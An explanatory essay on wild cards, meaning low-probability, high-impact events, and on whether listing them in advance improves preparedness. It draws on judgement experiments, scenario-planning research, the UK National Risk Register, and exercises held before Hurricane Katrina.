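# Whether naming low-probability surprises in advance improves preparedness

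## Wild cards, preparedness and two ways to prepare for surprise

In futures research, the study of possible and preferable futures, a wild card is an event that people judge unlikely but that would have very large consequences if it happened. Common examples are pandemics, financial crashes and surprise attacks. Futurists have compiled lists of wild cards since the early 1990s, and governments and large firms keep their own, in the belief that an organisation copes better with a surprise that somebody has named beforehand. Preparedness is the ability to respond well when an event happens, and people can think and write about an event for years without becoming prepared for it. The dispute over wild cards is about how much thinking and writing about them improves preparedness, and whether the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

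### What counts as a wild card

Silva's (2013) master's thesis, *Wild Cards*, traces the term to poker, where the holder of a wild card may give it any value. This gives the holder control and exposes the other players to a risk whose size and timing they cannot know. Futurists use the term for surprises that nobody controls in this way.

The term "wild card" gained early currency in 1992, when the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the French consultancy BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future in California published a joint report on wild cards for business readers. The report used the term for developments that were relatively improbable but would probably greatly affect how firms did business. John Rockfellow's 1994 article in *The Futurist* dropped the reference to business and defined a wild card as "an event having a low probability of occurrence, but an inordinately high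 impact". The lists spread quickly. In the acknowledgements of *The Road to 2012* (Petersen, 1993), a report for the US Coast Guard on the next two decades, the futurist John Petersen thanks Rockfellow and the Copenhagen institute for permission to use their wild cards.

Petersen, who ran a think tank called the Arlington Institute, later wrote the best-known book on the subject, *Out of the Blue*. In a short web version, *Wild Cards* (2001), he defines a wild card as global in scope, disruptive for good or ill, beyond the control of any single institution, group or individual, and fast. Speed is the most restrictive of these criteria. The mass entry of women into paid jobs in the 1950s surprised people and changed economies, but Petersen leaves it out because societies had time to adjust. He also leaves out world wars, because at least the aggressor sees them coming.

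Petersen's entries include a scientific breakthrough that yields cheap, clean and unlimited energy, and an epidemic that kills a large part of the world's population. Another is a rapid transition in Africa, either through poverty and famine into anarchy or towards democracy and a leading role in world affairs. Artificial intelligence appears further down, among the trends that could set off a wild card. Each entry is about a sentence long, and Petersen doesn't give a probability, a date or an office that would have to act.

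Not every definition of a wild card requires low probability, and the Finnish futurist Elina Hiltunen does not insist on it. Bengston, a social scientist at the US Forest Service, counts COVID-19 as a wild card in his review *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* (2023), even though epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years. An event that seems remote to a finance ministry may seem only a matter of time to a virologist. Bengston therefore sorts wild cards by how detectable they are in advance. Those "in plain sight", like the pandemic, have precedents or clear warning signs. Those "on the horizon", where he places the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, leave faint traces that someone with imagination, the right methods and some luck might notice. Those "over the horizon" cannot be detected in advance, so no list can contain them.

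### From a name to a performance

A list of wild cards can have several effects, roughly in sequence. It can draw decision-makers' attention to an event and lead them to treat it as a real possibility. They may then write plans that settle who does what, and the plans may attract money, staff, stocks, legal authority and time for practice. If the event happens, the organisation may perform better than it would have without the list.

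Success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next. In 1940 Matthew Ridgway, later a general, wrote a war game about a surprise attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Bengston recounts that his fellow officers refused to play it because they thought the attack too improbable to be a proper basis for manoeuvres. Professionals therefore had a named scenario for the attack about a year before it happened, and they noticed it but took it no further. Bengston also reports that the scenario planners Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall think identifying and monitoring a wild card does not move decision makers to act, and that making it believable may be the hardest task.

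Decision makers can also fail to act on a warning they believe. In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Wright and Goodwin discuss what the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call predictable surprises, which are crises for which the key decision makers had all the information they needed. Bazerman and Watkins count the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of Enron among them. On this account, the incentives discourage action because the cost is immediate and the benefit vague, nobody gets credit for a disaster that did not occur, and people with something to lose resist. Wright and Goodwin ask whether airlines would have paid to armour their cockpit doors before 2001. They clearly expect the answer to be no, but the example is a thought experiment and cannot show how often a believed warning goes unfunded.

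If, for illustration, half of all listed events made it through each of the five steps, about three in a hundred would end in a better response. The real proportions are unknown, and the steps do not always depend on one another. An agency may drill well because the law requires it, even if nobody believes in the scenario, and its staff may be good enough to handle an event that was on no list.

There is also less evidence for the later steps. Researchers can measure attention and belief with a questionnaire, and they can count plans and budgets if they have access to them. They can observe performance only when the event happens, which is seldom for wild cards, so they rely instead on exercises and on emergencies that resemble the listed one. The following sections cover the steps in order.

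### The case for listing

Petersen's first rule in *Wild Cards* is that thinking about a wild card has value only if people do it beforehand. Since he expects more of these events, he concludes that the only effective defence is to start thinking about them systematically now. He argues that knowing about a possible event may let people defuse it before it breaks out, and otherwise gives them a head start on adjusting. The more people know about the event, he claims, the less threatening it becomes, "because the solutions become obvious". This is his boldest claim, and he gives no example of it coming true. It is also hard to reconcile with his third rule, that the usual political, economic and military tools will often be inadequate for events of this size.

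Bengston argues more carefully that organisations that decide early can avoid costs, that those that have planned for a possible event react faster in the crisis, and that people who explore a bad event sometimes find opportunities in it. He bases these claims on earlier writings about wild cards. Silva surveyed that literature and found that 65% of the 71 relevant articles were theoretical.

Advocates of listing wild cards also argue that although any one is improbable, there are many of them. Bengston cites a Deutsche Bank estimate of a 33% chance that at least one of four "massive" risks would occur within ten years, and a 56% chance within twenty. The chance rises with the length of the list. If a hundred independent events each had a 1% chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. But this is at least as good a reason to prepare for surprises in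 general. The planner in that example should expect a surprise in most years, yet a plan for any particular event would go unused for a century on average, so measures that help with many events at once are worth far more than a plan for one.

Naming a wild card also helps people know what to watch for, a subtler benefit that survives this objection. Futurists advise organisations to scan for weak signals, the faint and ambiguous early hints of a large change. Silva reports an observation by the futures scholar Pierre Rossel that once someone has postulated a wild card, possible signals of it come to mind easily, whereas a stray signal with no scenario around it does not readily suggest a wild card. Experiments on judgement bear on whether people who watch for a named surprise then watch less carefully for everything else.

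### The case against predicting rare events

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who popularised the term "black swan" for extreme events that nobody foresees, has argued the opposite with several co-authors. In a 2009 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Taleb, Daniel Goldstein and Mark Spitznagel put trying to manage risk by predicting extreme events first among the mistakes that executives make. They argued that such predictions have a dismal record, and that managers who concentrate on a few extreme scenarios neglect the others and so become more vulnerable. They recommended asking what a shock of any origin would do to the firm, and keeping the slack that would absorb it, in the form of idle capacity, spare parts, cash and low debt. They compared this slack to the second kidney, which looks inefficient until a person needs it. Spyros Makridakis and Taleb, who edited a journal issue on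 low predictability in the same year, added that people wrongly believe both that accurate forecasts are possible and that they can reliably measure how uncertain the forecasts are.

People can make rational decisions about very unlikely events when they can calculate the probability. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, give the example of the British national lottery, where anyone can work out that a given set of numbers has one chance in 13,983,816. Forecast probabilities have to be checked against outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on a tenth of the days for which she announced a 10% chance of rain. Nobody can run that check on rare events because there are too few cases, and the past cases that do exist probably leave out the most extreme ones. A wrong model can therefore go unnoticed for a long time.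 Goodwin and Wright repeat Taleb's example of financial models that assume price changes are normally distributed. On that assumption, the stock market crash of October 1987, a fall of twenty standard deviations, should happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe.

According to Wright and Goodwin, Taleb also doubts that anyone could trace the causes forward, because small differences grow and some causes do not exist yet. An astronomer can predict the orbits of two planets more or less indefinitely, but a third small body, harmless at first, may later upset the predictions. A medieval scholar asked to forecast the modern world would have had to think of electricity and the atomic bomb, and anyone who knows enough about an invention to predict it has nearly invented it. Wright and Goodwin also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected some 28,000 predictions about politics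 and economics from about 280 experts, who usually did no better than simple statistical models. Those predictions were not specifically about wild cards, so the finding supports modesty about experts but settles little about rare events.

These criticisms apply less to a list like Petersen's than they first seem to, because he makes no predictions and his entries carry no odds that could be miscalibrated. The argument about calibration applies to lists that score each entry for likelihood and rank them by it, and even there it is weaker for hazards with long records, such as earthquakes and hurricanes. The criticism about neglect does apply to Petersen, since any list directs attention to some things and away from others. Wright and Goodwin's point about scenarios also applies. They point out that a detailed story combines many uncertain outcomes, so the chance that events will follow it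 exactly is infinitesimal. If a planner fills out "global epidemic" with a particular virus, route and death toll, that exact epidemic will almost certainly not occur.

An organisation that follows the advice to be robust still has to decide which slack to hold. Spare cash helps a firm through a fall in demand but does little for a hospital that has run out of ventilators, and a manager who buys spare ventilators already has some kind of danger in mind. Goodwin and Wright find every forecasting method inadequate for rare events. They recommend either protecting the organisation against bad surprises while leaving it free to gain from good ones, or creating conditions in which people challenge their own thinking, for instance by appointing a devil's advocate. A list of wild cards could prompt such challenges even if every entry on it were wrong.

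### Anticipation and resilience

Sandro Mendonça, Miguel Pina e Cunha, Jari Kaivo-oja and Frank Ruff tried to combine the approaches in a 2004 article in the journal *Futures*. They proposed that organisations scan for weak signals of the wild cards that produce them, and prepare for the rest by cultivating improvisation, the skill of devising a response while carrying it out with whatever is at hand. In later work, which Silva summarises, Mendonça and colleagues describe the gain from imagining wild cards and scanning for signals as a state of mind better equipped for unfamiliar prospects. This benefit is more modest than Petersen's obvious solutions, and harder to test. Bengston, an advocate of wild-card planning, makes a similar division, with expert monitoring for what is in plain sight and imagination for what is on the horizon. For surprises beyond the horizon, Bengston relies only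 on general resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks that nobody foresaw, rather than on naming them in advance.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky explained when each approach makes sense. He defined anticipation as predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, and resilience as coping with dangers once they have appeared and learning to bounce back. He based the choice on how well people can predict the danger and how much they know about how to deal with it. He favoured anticipation where they can predict it well and know an effective remedy, and resilience where they have neither a good prediction nor a remedy. He also leaned towards resilience in the mixed cases. People who see a danger coming but have no remedy can do little with that knowledge, and people who have a remedy but cannot tell where the danger will strike must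 apply it everywhere.

His reasons were partly economic. Most of the dangers that people fear never arrive, so a society that guards against all of them uses up resources it could have used against the few that do. Defences against one expected danger are hard to convert to another use, whereas wealth, knowledge and the ability to organise can be used against whatever danger arrives. But resilience depends on surviving the first blow. Trial and error works because people can recover from their errors and learn from them, so the argument for it fails when nobody would recover, however poor the forecasts are.

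Resilience is the better strategy for most true wild cards under Wildavsky's test, since they are by definition hard to predict. Bengston's "in plain sight" events are the exception, and a named plan for these may well be worth making. Emergency managers have developed a practical compromise called all-hazards planning, which builds emergency plans around the tasks that many different disasters require, such as warning the public, evacuating people and treating the injured. Short supplements cover what is specific to particular hazards.

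## What naming an event does to people's judgement

Anyone who reads a list of dangers has to weigh the listed events against everything the list leaves out. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people give too little weight to possibilities nobody has spelled out, and that naming a possibility is often enough to make people give it more weight. This is the best experimental support for the belief that people will consider a wild card if it is listed. They may still misjudge it, though, and some of the same research suggests that naming an event can lead people to give it too much weight.

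### Missing branches on a fault tree

Engineers use a fault tree to diagram the ways a system can fail, with branches connecting the failure to its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when some branches are missing, using the familiar example of a car that will not start.

Ninety-three students saw a tree diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine, mischief and "all other problems". When they divided 100 starting failures among the branches, they put an average of 7.8 under "all other problems". Another 29 students saw the tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. The first group had attributed 39 failures to those three branches, so the second group should have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put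 14 there. They assigned most of the missing failures to the causes still listed, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43. A further 26 students, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, put 23 failures under "all other problems" when they should have put 61.

The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility, so a note saying that a list of hazards is not exhaustive is unlikely to help much.

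The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about fifteen years' experience on average. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but its figures show them doing a little better than that. Mechanics whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches put 21.5 failures under "all other problems", compared with the 44 implied by the answers of mechanics with the full tree. They had moved about 40% of the missing failures to that category, against 16% for students with the same tree. There were only 29 mechanics, so chance may explain part of the difference. But in the experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about a subject were also less biased by missing branches, though they still did not adjust fully. An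 experienced emergency planner will probably notice some of what a list omits and overlook the rest.

People who saw only a branch's label judged it about as troublesome as did people who saw its parts listed. That is encouraging for anyone who writes one-sentence entries, as Petersen did, but the result may not carry over to less familiar events. Everybody knows what a flat battery is, while few readers could say what a label like "rapid transition in Africa" covers. The way the compilers divided the causes mattered more. People attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. By the same logic, an agency that splits "flooding" into river flooding and coastal flooding may make floods look like a larger share of the danger without any new evidence.

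In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged the car less likely overall to fail to start. If that carries over to hazards, a short list hides particular events and also makes the whole situation look safer than it is, which is a good argument for a fuller list.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In standard probability theory, the probability belongs to the event, however anyone describes it. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probability to descriptions. Each description has some amount of "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of description A as opposed to description B is A's share of the total:

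P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The main assumption of support theory is that "unpacking" a vague description into specific possibilities generally increases its support. "Death from an accident" brings less to mind than "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", although both phrases cover the same deaths.

Suppose an official is judging what will cause her city's next serious emergency. Flooding and "something else" each have a support of 40 in her mind, so she gives flooding a probability of 40/80, or 50%. A colleague then replaces "something else" with power failure, cyberattack and epidemic. If these are the only alternatives and their supports are 25, 20 and 15, their total is 60. The probability she gives flooding then falls to 40/100, or 40%, and the probability of everything else rises from 50% to 60%, although she has learned nothing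 new about the city.

Suppose four officials each judge a different one of these causes against all the others, which are left unnamed. The other causes get less support when grouped together than they would if listed separately. If their grouped support is 40, 50, 55 and 60 in the four cases, the officials will give flooding 50%, power failure 33%, cyberattack 27% and epidemic 20%. These probabilities add up to 130%, though only one of the four can be the cause. Each official has overrated the event he was asked about.

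In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found that doctors judged a group of possible diagnoses more likely when more of them were named, and judged the diagnoses already listed less likely. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors judged the probabilities of two diagnoses and of "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list. Logically, "none of the above" on the short list should have matched the total for the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long one. Instead, the doctors gave it an average of 50% on the short list, against a total of 69% on the long one. The average for gastroenteritis, which appeared on both lists, was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

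In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged the probability of only one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for between one and ten years, or survival for longer. The averages added up to 164%. Forgetfulness cannot explain this, since doctors know that a patient may live for five years. Each doctor paid more attention to the outcome they had to judge. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities and both were explicit. Medical students in Toronto put a patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and others put his chance of dying there at 21%.

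The researchers also tested whether naming possible diagnoses changes what people recommend. They described a woman with fever and headache to 148 medical students and said that many diagnoses were possible. They mentioned only sinusitis as an example to half of the students, and added four more serious conditions for the others. In the first group 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% in the second. This is closer to the claim that naming improves preparedness than any probability judgement is, because the names changed a recommended action. However, the students were not treating a real patient, and the experiment does not show whether the extra scans would have been worthwhile.

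Support theory does not hold for every kind of name. Edward Wisniewski and his co-authors suggested that people interpret a category narrowly, in terms of its typical members, and found that naming an untypical member could lower the category's judged probability. Someone who takes "transport failure" to mean storms and strikes might, for example, judge "transport failure, such as damage from a solar storm" less likely than "transport failure" alone. The possibilities named in the fault-tree and medical experiments were mostly ordinary ones that people had overlooked. Wild cards are untypical almost by definition, so a name alone may raise their judged probability less than those experiments suggest.

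### When a name gives an event too much weight

People sometimes overestimate rare risks. In research that Slovic and colleagues summarise, students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from various causes. They guessed about 560 deaths from tornadoes, when the actual figure was about 100, and about 180 from botulism, which killed two. They guessed fewer than 1,500 from diabetes, which killed almost 39,000.

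The questionnaire named every cause, so naming alone was not enough to produce sound estimates. The researchers attributed many of the errors to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely if examples are easy to recall or imagine. Tornadoes, for example, make the news more often than diabetes.

Slovic and colleagues inferred that discussing a remote hazard may raise its perceived risk regardless of the evidence. Their example is the early debate on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Leading scientists in the field publicly raised the remote possibility that newly made organisms might escape and cause contamination. They soon regretted it, because people discussing the danger often forgot that it was hypothetical. Similarly, an engineer who explains why each possible leak from a nuclear waste store is improbable may leave the audience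 thinking that a surprising number of things could go wrong.

Naming an unlikely event can correct people's neglect of it, but it can also lead them to give it too much weight. When people use a list of such events to set priorities, the entries that gain the most weight are likely to be those that make the best stories.

### Experiments on scenario exercises

Scenario planners name an event and also describe how it might come about, hoping to make people less confident that the future will resemble the present. Slovic and colleagues report that when people set bounds they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity, the true value fell outside those bounds 20% to 50% of the time. If scenario exercises reduce this overconfidence, people should set wider bounds after them.

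In 1993, the management scholar Paul Schoemaker asked participants to estimate the future value of a business variable, and to give a range they were 90% sure would contain it, before and after a simulated scenario exercise. He reported that the ranges widened, and took this as a sign that people recognised more uncertainty. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek used the same measure in 1996, but Wright and Goodwin cite their work in suggesting that constructing scenarios may by itself make people more confident that they can foresee the future.

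The two results are compatible, because a person can accept that prices might move further than she had thought and still feel that she now understands what moves them. Wright and Goodwin attribute the added confidence to the "simulation heuristic", Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's term for judging how likely an outcome is by how easily one can imagine the steps towards it. If a story has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only about a 17% chance, but a well-told story seems likelier than that. Wright and Goodwin suggest that planners write several scenarios with different causal chains, so that no single story dominates their thinking.

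They also warn that people build scenarios from the ideas they already have. Participants regularly emphasise exchange rates, interest rates and the national economy, and continue to neglect whatever lies outside their habits of thought. Writing scenarios may even strengthen those habits.

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether the wording of the task could widen people's thinking. In intuitive logics, the standard method of scenario planning, planners diagram the forces that affect an issue, then assign each diagram the two most extreme plausible outcomes. The researchers suspected that the word "plausible" keeps people's thinking close to what has happened before.

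Researchers recruited 264 people with university degrees through a paid online platform. After a short training session, each participant studied diagrams about COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. Participants saw a current figure for each, such as a median house price of £264,244 in August 2021, and gave a high and a low value for a date six or twelve months later. One group gave "probable" values, another "plausible" values and another "surprising" ones. The researchers measured how far the two estimates together departed from the current figure.

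With the simpler diagrams, the average range for house prices was about £66,000 for the prompt "probable", £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 for "surprising". The table gives the differences between prompts as effect sizes (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Comparison of ranges | COVID-19 deaths | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| "Surprising" against "plausible" | 0.29 | 0.66 |
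| "Surprising" against "probable" | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| "Plausible" against "probable" | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.27 |

The house-price result is solid, but the COVID-19 result is weaker. The gap between the "surprising" and "plausible" ranges for COVID-19 is significant at the usual threshold only because the researchers used a one-sided test. With the simpler diagrams, the "surprising" range averaged about 40,000 deaths, but the standard deviation was about 124,000, which suggests that a few very large answers raised the average. With the more complex diagrams, the "surprising" range was no wider than the "plausible" one.

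Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not domain experts, though people in a real scenario exercise usually are. The participants also worked alone for about twenty minutes, whereas a full exercise may take a group several days. The study measured the width of the estimates, so it does not show whether the wider ones were better.

Even so, the experiment exposes a problem with lists that admit only plausible events. Participants treated "plausible" as nearly the same as "probable", so a committee that asks its members for plausible extremes may screen out the surprises it wants to find. Derbyshire and colleagues also consider an older proposal to add an "other" category to risk assessments for scenarios that nobody has thought of. They argue that acknowledging such scenarios does not by itself prevent surprise, and that assessors should identify as many specific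 possibilities as they can instead of leaving them in "other". The students who put too little into "all other problems" support their doubts about the category.

### When imagining more outcomes makes forecasts worse

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists judged the probabilities of several possible futures for a country, imagined in detail how each might come about, and then judged again. As they imagined more outcomes, they raised their probabilities until the figures for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one, and their accuracy fell. The experts most prone to this were the open-minded ones Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were otherwise his better forecasters, because they more readily believed each new story.

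Support theory predicts this result, since each scenario spells out one possibility while the others stay vague. It also casts doubt on the advice to write several scenarios to correct overconfidence in one, because people may come to overrate all of them.

A forecaster who assigns probabilities to mutually exclusive outcomes can check whether they add up to 100% and scale them down if they exceed it. A list of wild cards can't be checked this way, because an epidemic, a financial crash and a solar storm can all happen in the same decade. Suppose a list has twenty events, each with a true chance of 5% over ten years, and a workshop persuades participants to put each at 20%. They will expect four of the events to happen when the average is one, and adding up the probabilities won't reveal the error.

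The harm done by overestimating an event's probability depends on how the estimate is used. A planner who has never considered an event may act as if its probability were zero, and for that planner some overestimation does less harm than neglect. Overestimation does more harm when officials use the probabilities to decide which of twenty dangers should get the money. It seems reasonable to use imaginative exercises to decide what goes on the list of dangers, and to estimate their probabilities separately, using past frequencies where they exist.

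### If-then plans

A belief about an event's probability does not always lead to action. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied a simple way of connecting the two, which he called an implementation intention. The person decides in advance on a cue and a response, in the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". Someone who wants to exercise more might decide that if it is Monday and she has left the office, she will go straight to the pool. Gollwitzer argues that naming the cue makes it easier to notice, and that linking it to a response lets the person act without deliberating again.

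In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then planning and found an average effect of 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals, on the same scale as the effect sizes above. In 2024 a meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. If-then planning therefore has much broader evidence than scenario planning, and it is the clearest case in which naming an event beforehand changes what people do when it occurs.

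An entry on a list of wild cards usually supplies only the "if" of an if-then plan. Petersen's "global epidemic", for example, names an event but no response. It is also a poor cue, because a cue works when people can recognise it at once, and an epidemic begins as a handful of odd illnesses. A usable version would name a threshold, such as a number of confirmed cases, and an official who must act when the count reaches it. Some surgical teams use crisis checklists that have this form.

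Even a well-made if-then plan for a disaster would differ from most of those that psychologists have tested. Participants in those studies typically already wanted the outcome, acted alone and met the cue within days or weeks. A flood plan may go unused for decades and be passed on to people who did not write it, and many offices must cooperate to carry it out. The cue may also take an unfamiliar form, a problem that airlines have studied in training pilots for unexpected events.

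Most of the research on naming measures beliefs, stated choices or small personal actions, and none of the experiments described here observed an organisation before and during an emergency. Participants did not have to compete with colleagues for a budget. The Toronto students could recommend a scan without finding a free scanner, and Derbyshire's participants imagined deaths but did not have to prepare a hospital for them.

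## How a listed event becomes a plan, a budget or a drill

A government has staff, money and legal duties that volunteers in an experiment lack, so a national list of dangers gives a better idea of what happens after an event is named. The United Kingdom publishes such a list, the National Risk Register, along with much of the method behind it. The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document used by ministries and local emergency planners. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026.

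### How an event enters the UK register

UK officials find candidate events by consulting ministries, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, government scientists and outside experts. An event qualifies if it would do substantial harm at the national level. Each entry has a "lead government department" that handles the subject from day to day. The environment department is responsible for flooding, for example, and the health department for pandemics. The government's *National Risk Register* (2025) lists events whose consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, represent those of many other emergencies, and does not try to include every danger.

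Most of the 95 entries in the 2026 edition are much less exotic than Petersen's, and officials added or revised several of them after similar events had happened. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials added an entry on digital failure because of the global IT outage of July 2024, and one on cyber attacks against water systems because of reported attacks on that sector. They also revised the entry on a national power cut after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Officials describe every entry as a realistic possibility, so many wild cards would not qualify.

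The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely variations. Instructions to departments, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), require a "challenging yet plausible" scenario based on intelligence, data or historical precedent. This common standard stops one department from submitting its worst case while another submits its best. The scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill.

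Asking for a "plausible" scenario may screen out surprises, as the experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues suggested. Officials with access to intelligence and expert advice may do better than the participants, but requiring a precedent also makes it hard to write a scenario for an event without one.

### Scoring likelihood and impact

The department then estimates the chance that the worst-case scenario will occur at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks. It uses data and models where it has them. For attacks, it weighs the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets. It scores impact in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combines the scores into one figure. The table gives the scale for likelihood and two of the scales for impact.

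| Score | Chance of the scenario | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The scales let planners put very different dangers on one chart, but with some loss of accuracy. Officials assess attacks over a shorter period than accidents because threats change quickly, so two events with the same annual probability can get different scores. If an accident and an attack each have a 2% chance of happening in any year, the accident has a chance of almost 10% over five years and scores 4, while the attack has a chance of about 4% over two years and scores 3. The top impact score also has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 1,500 people and a pandemic that kills 200,000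 both score 5 for deaths, although they would need responses of very different sizes.

Panels of specialists from industry, universities, charities and government then challenge the scores. Each panel has an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on the first year of the government's resilience programme. The published charts show uncertainty as lines around each score. For the most sensitive dangers, officials publish only an average for a group of related scenarios.

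Auditors have criticised the reliance on a single scenario. Mfon Akpan of the National Audit Office told peers that a reasonable worst case does not cover everything that could go wrong in extreme circumstances (House of Lords National Resilience Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). The government is now reviewing the method, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and plans changes from 2027.

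### From the register to local planners

The classified assessment goes to Local Resilience Forums, of which England has 38. These are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that plan for a particular area. The forums also need to know what an emergency would demand of them. The UK government's *Local Responder Risk assessment duty* (2012) describes a second document for this purpose, the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, which converts the scenarios into planning figures for consequences that different emergencies share.

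Each forum uses the national material to write a Community Risk Register. Cumbria, which has remote rural communities, gives priority to fuel deliveries and satellite navigation, while Lincolnshire plans for surges from the North Sea. In the London borough of Hillingdon, a working group assesses how likely and how damaging each nationally written scenario would be locally, according to the council's *Hillingdon Multi-Agency Community Risk Register*. Departments and forums are meant to use the information to write response plans and build capabilities, according to *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the national method.

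No step in this procedure allocates money to an entry. Matt Boughton, a council leader who speaks on resilience for the Local Government Association, told the Lords committee that years of funding cuts make it hard for councils to put resilience ahead of daily services. Sian Jones of the National Audit Office said government is generally much better at response than at preparedness, and that responsibility can get lost between the Cabinet Office, the lead department, its agencies and local responders. Since the public inquiry into COVID-19, the UK government has made the Cabinet Office joint lead for risks that affect the whole system, but the lead departments remain in charge of most of the planning.

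Defence Online (2026) reports about £1 billion for health protection under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. By comparison, a programme to strengthen Local Resilience Forums in five areas has £3.5 million for 2026–27. The register had listed pandemics among the most serious risks for years, but the new strategy followed a pandemic that killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, so it is hard to credit the register with the funding.

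The government also checks the results of its planning through its National Capabilities Assessment, which compares 23 response capabilities with the demands of the worst-case scenarios. In 2026 a dedicated team challenged the findings for the first time. A parallel assessment examines local forums on tasks such as evacuation and flood response. The results measure preparedness better than the number of plans would, but the national assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot see which entries have led to adequate capabilities.

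### Listed events that occurred in 2025 and 2026

The Cabinet Office's progress report lists emergencies from the previous year. Officials had already named most of these kinds of event in the 2025 register. England had drought and heatwaves in the summer of 2025 and a record-breaking hot spell in June 2026. Three storms caused severe disruption in January. Terrorists attacked a synagogue in Manchester and, later, people in Golders Green in London. A hantavirus outbreak on the ship *Hondius* fits the register's entry on emerging infectious diseases, but a meningitis outbreak in Kent is harder to match to an entry.

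In the 2025 edition, officials raised the likelihood score for a disruption to global oil trade routes from 2 to 3, which still meant a chance of no more than 5% over the assessment period. By July 2026, conflict in the Middle East had closed the Strait of Hormuz. This one event cannot show that the estimate was wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen and the closure may differ from the scenario that officials scored.

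The Cabinet Office does not match its emergencies with register entries, record whether any reached the reasonable worst case, or compare the response with what it would have been without the entry. Most of the emergencies were also familiar hazards that would have had plans anyway. A yearly record of which scenarios had occurred would at least make the likelihood scores testable. Goodwin and Wright's objection that rare events are too few to check applies to single entries, but over a decade or two officials could pool all the entries that scored 4 and check whether 5% to 25% of them had happened in each period.

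### Exercises held before Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19

The later steps are easier to see in exercises, because exercises produce written lessons to compare with what happened. In several cases a real emergency followed within a few years.

In July 2004, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and Louisiana brought together about 300 officials to plan for "Hurricane Pam", an imaginary slow-moving storm that pushed water over the levees of New Orleans. The planners' models projected more than 60,000 deaths. Participants drafted plans for search and rescue, shelters and medical care, but the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. Senate investigators found that FEMA had cancelled follow-up workshops because it could not find about $15,000 for participants' travel. Louisiana's transport department had accepted responsibility in 2005 for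 moving people who could not evacuate themselves, but its head admitted to the investigators that it had made no plans to do so.

Some of the work was useful. Planners met to discuss temporary medical care only days before Katrina, and Louisiana officials told Congress that this part of the planning had helped them. More than a million people left the region by road, and that evacuation also went well, but little of its success was due to the exercise because the state had redesigned its traffic scheme after a chaotic evacuation for a real storm, Hurricane Ivan, in September 2004.

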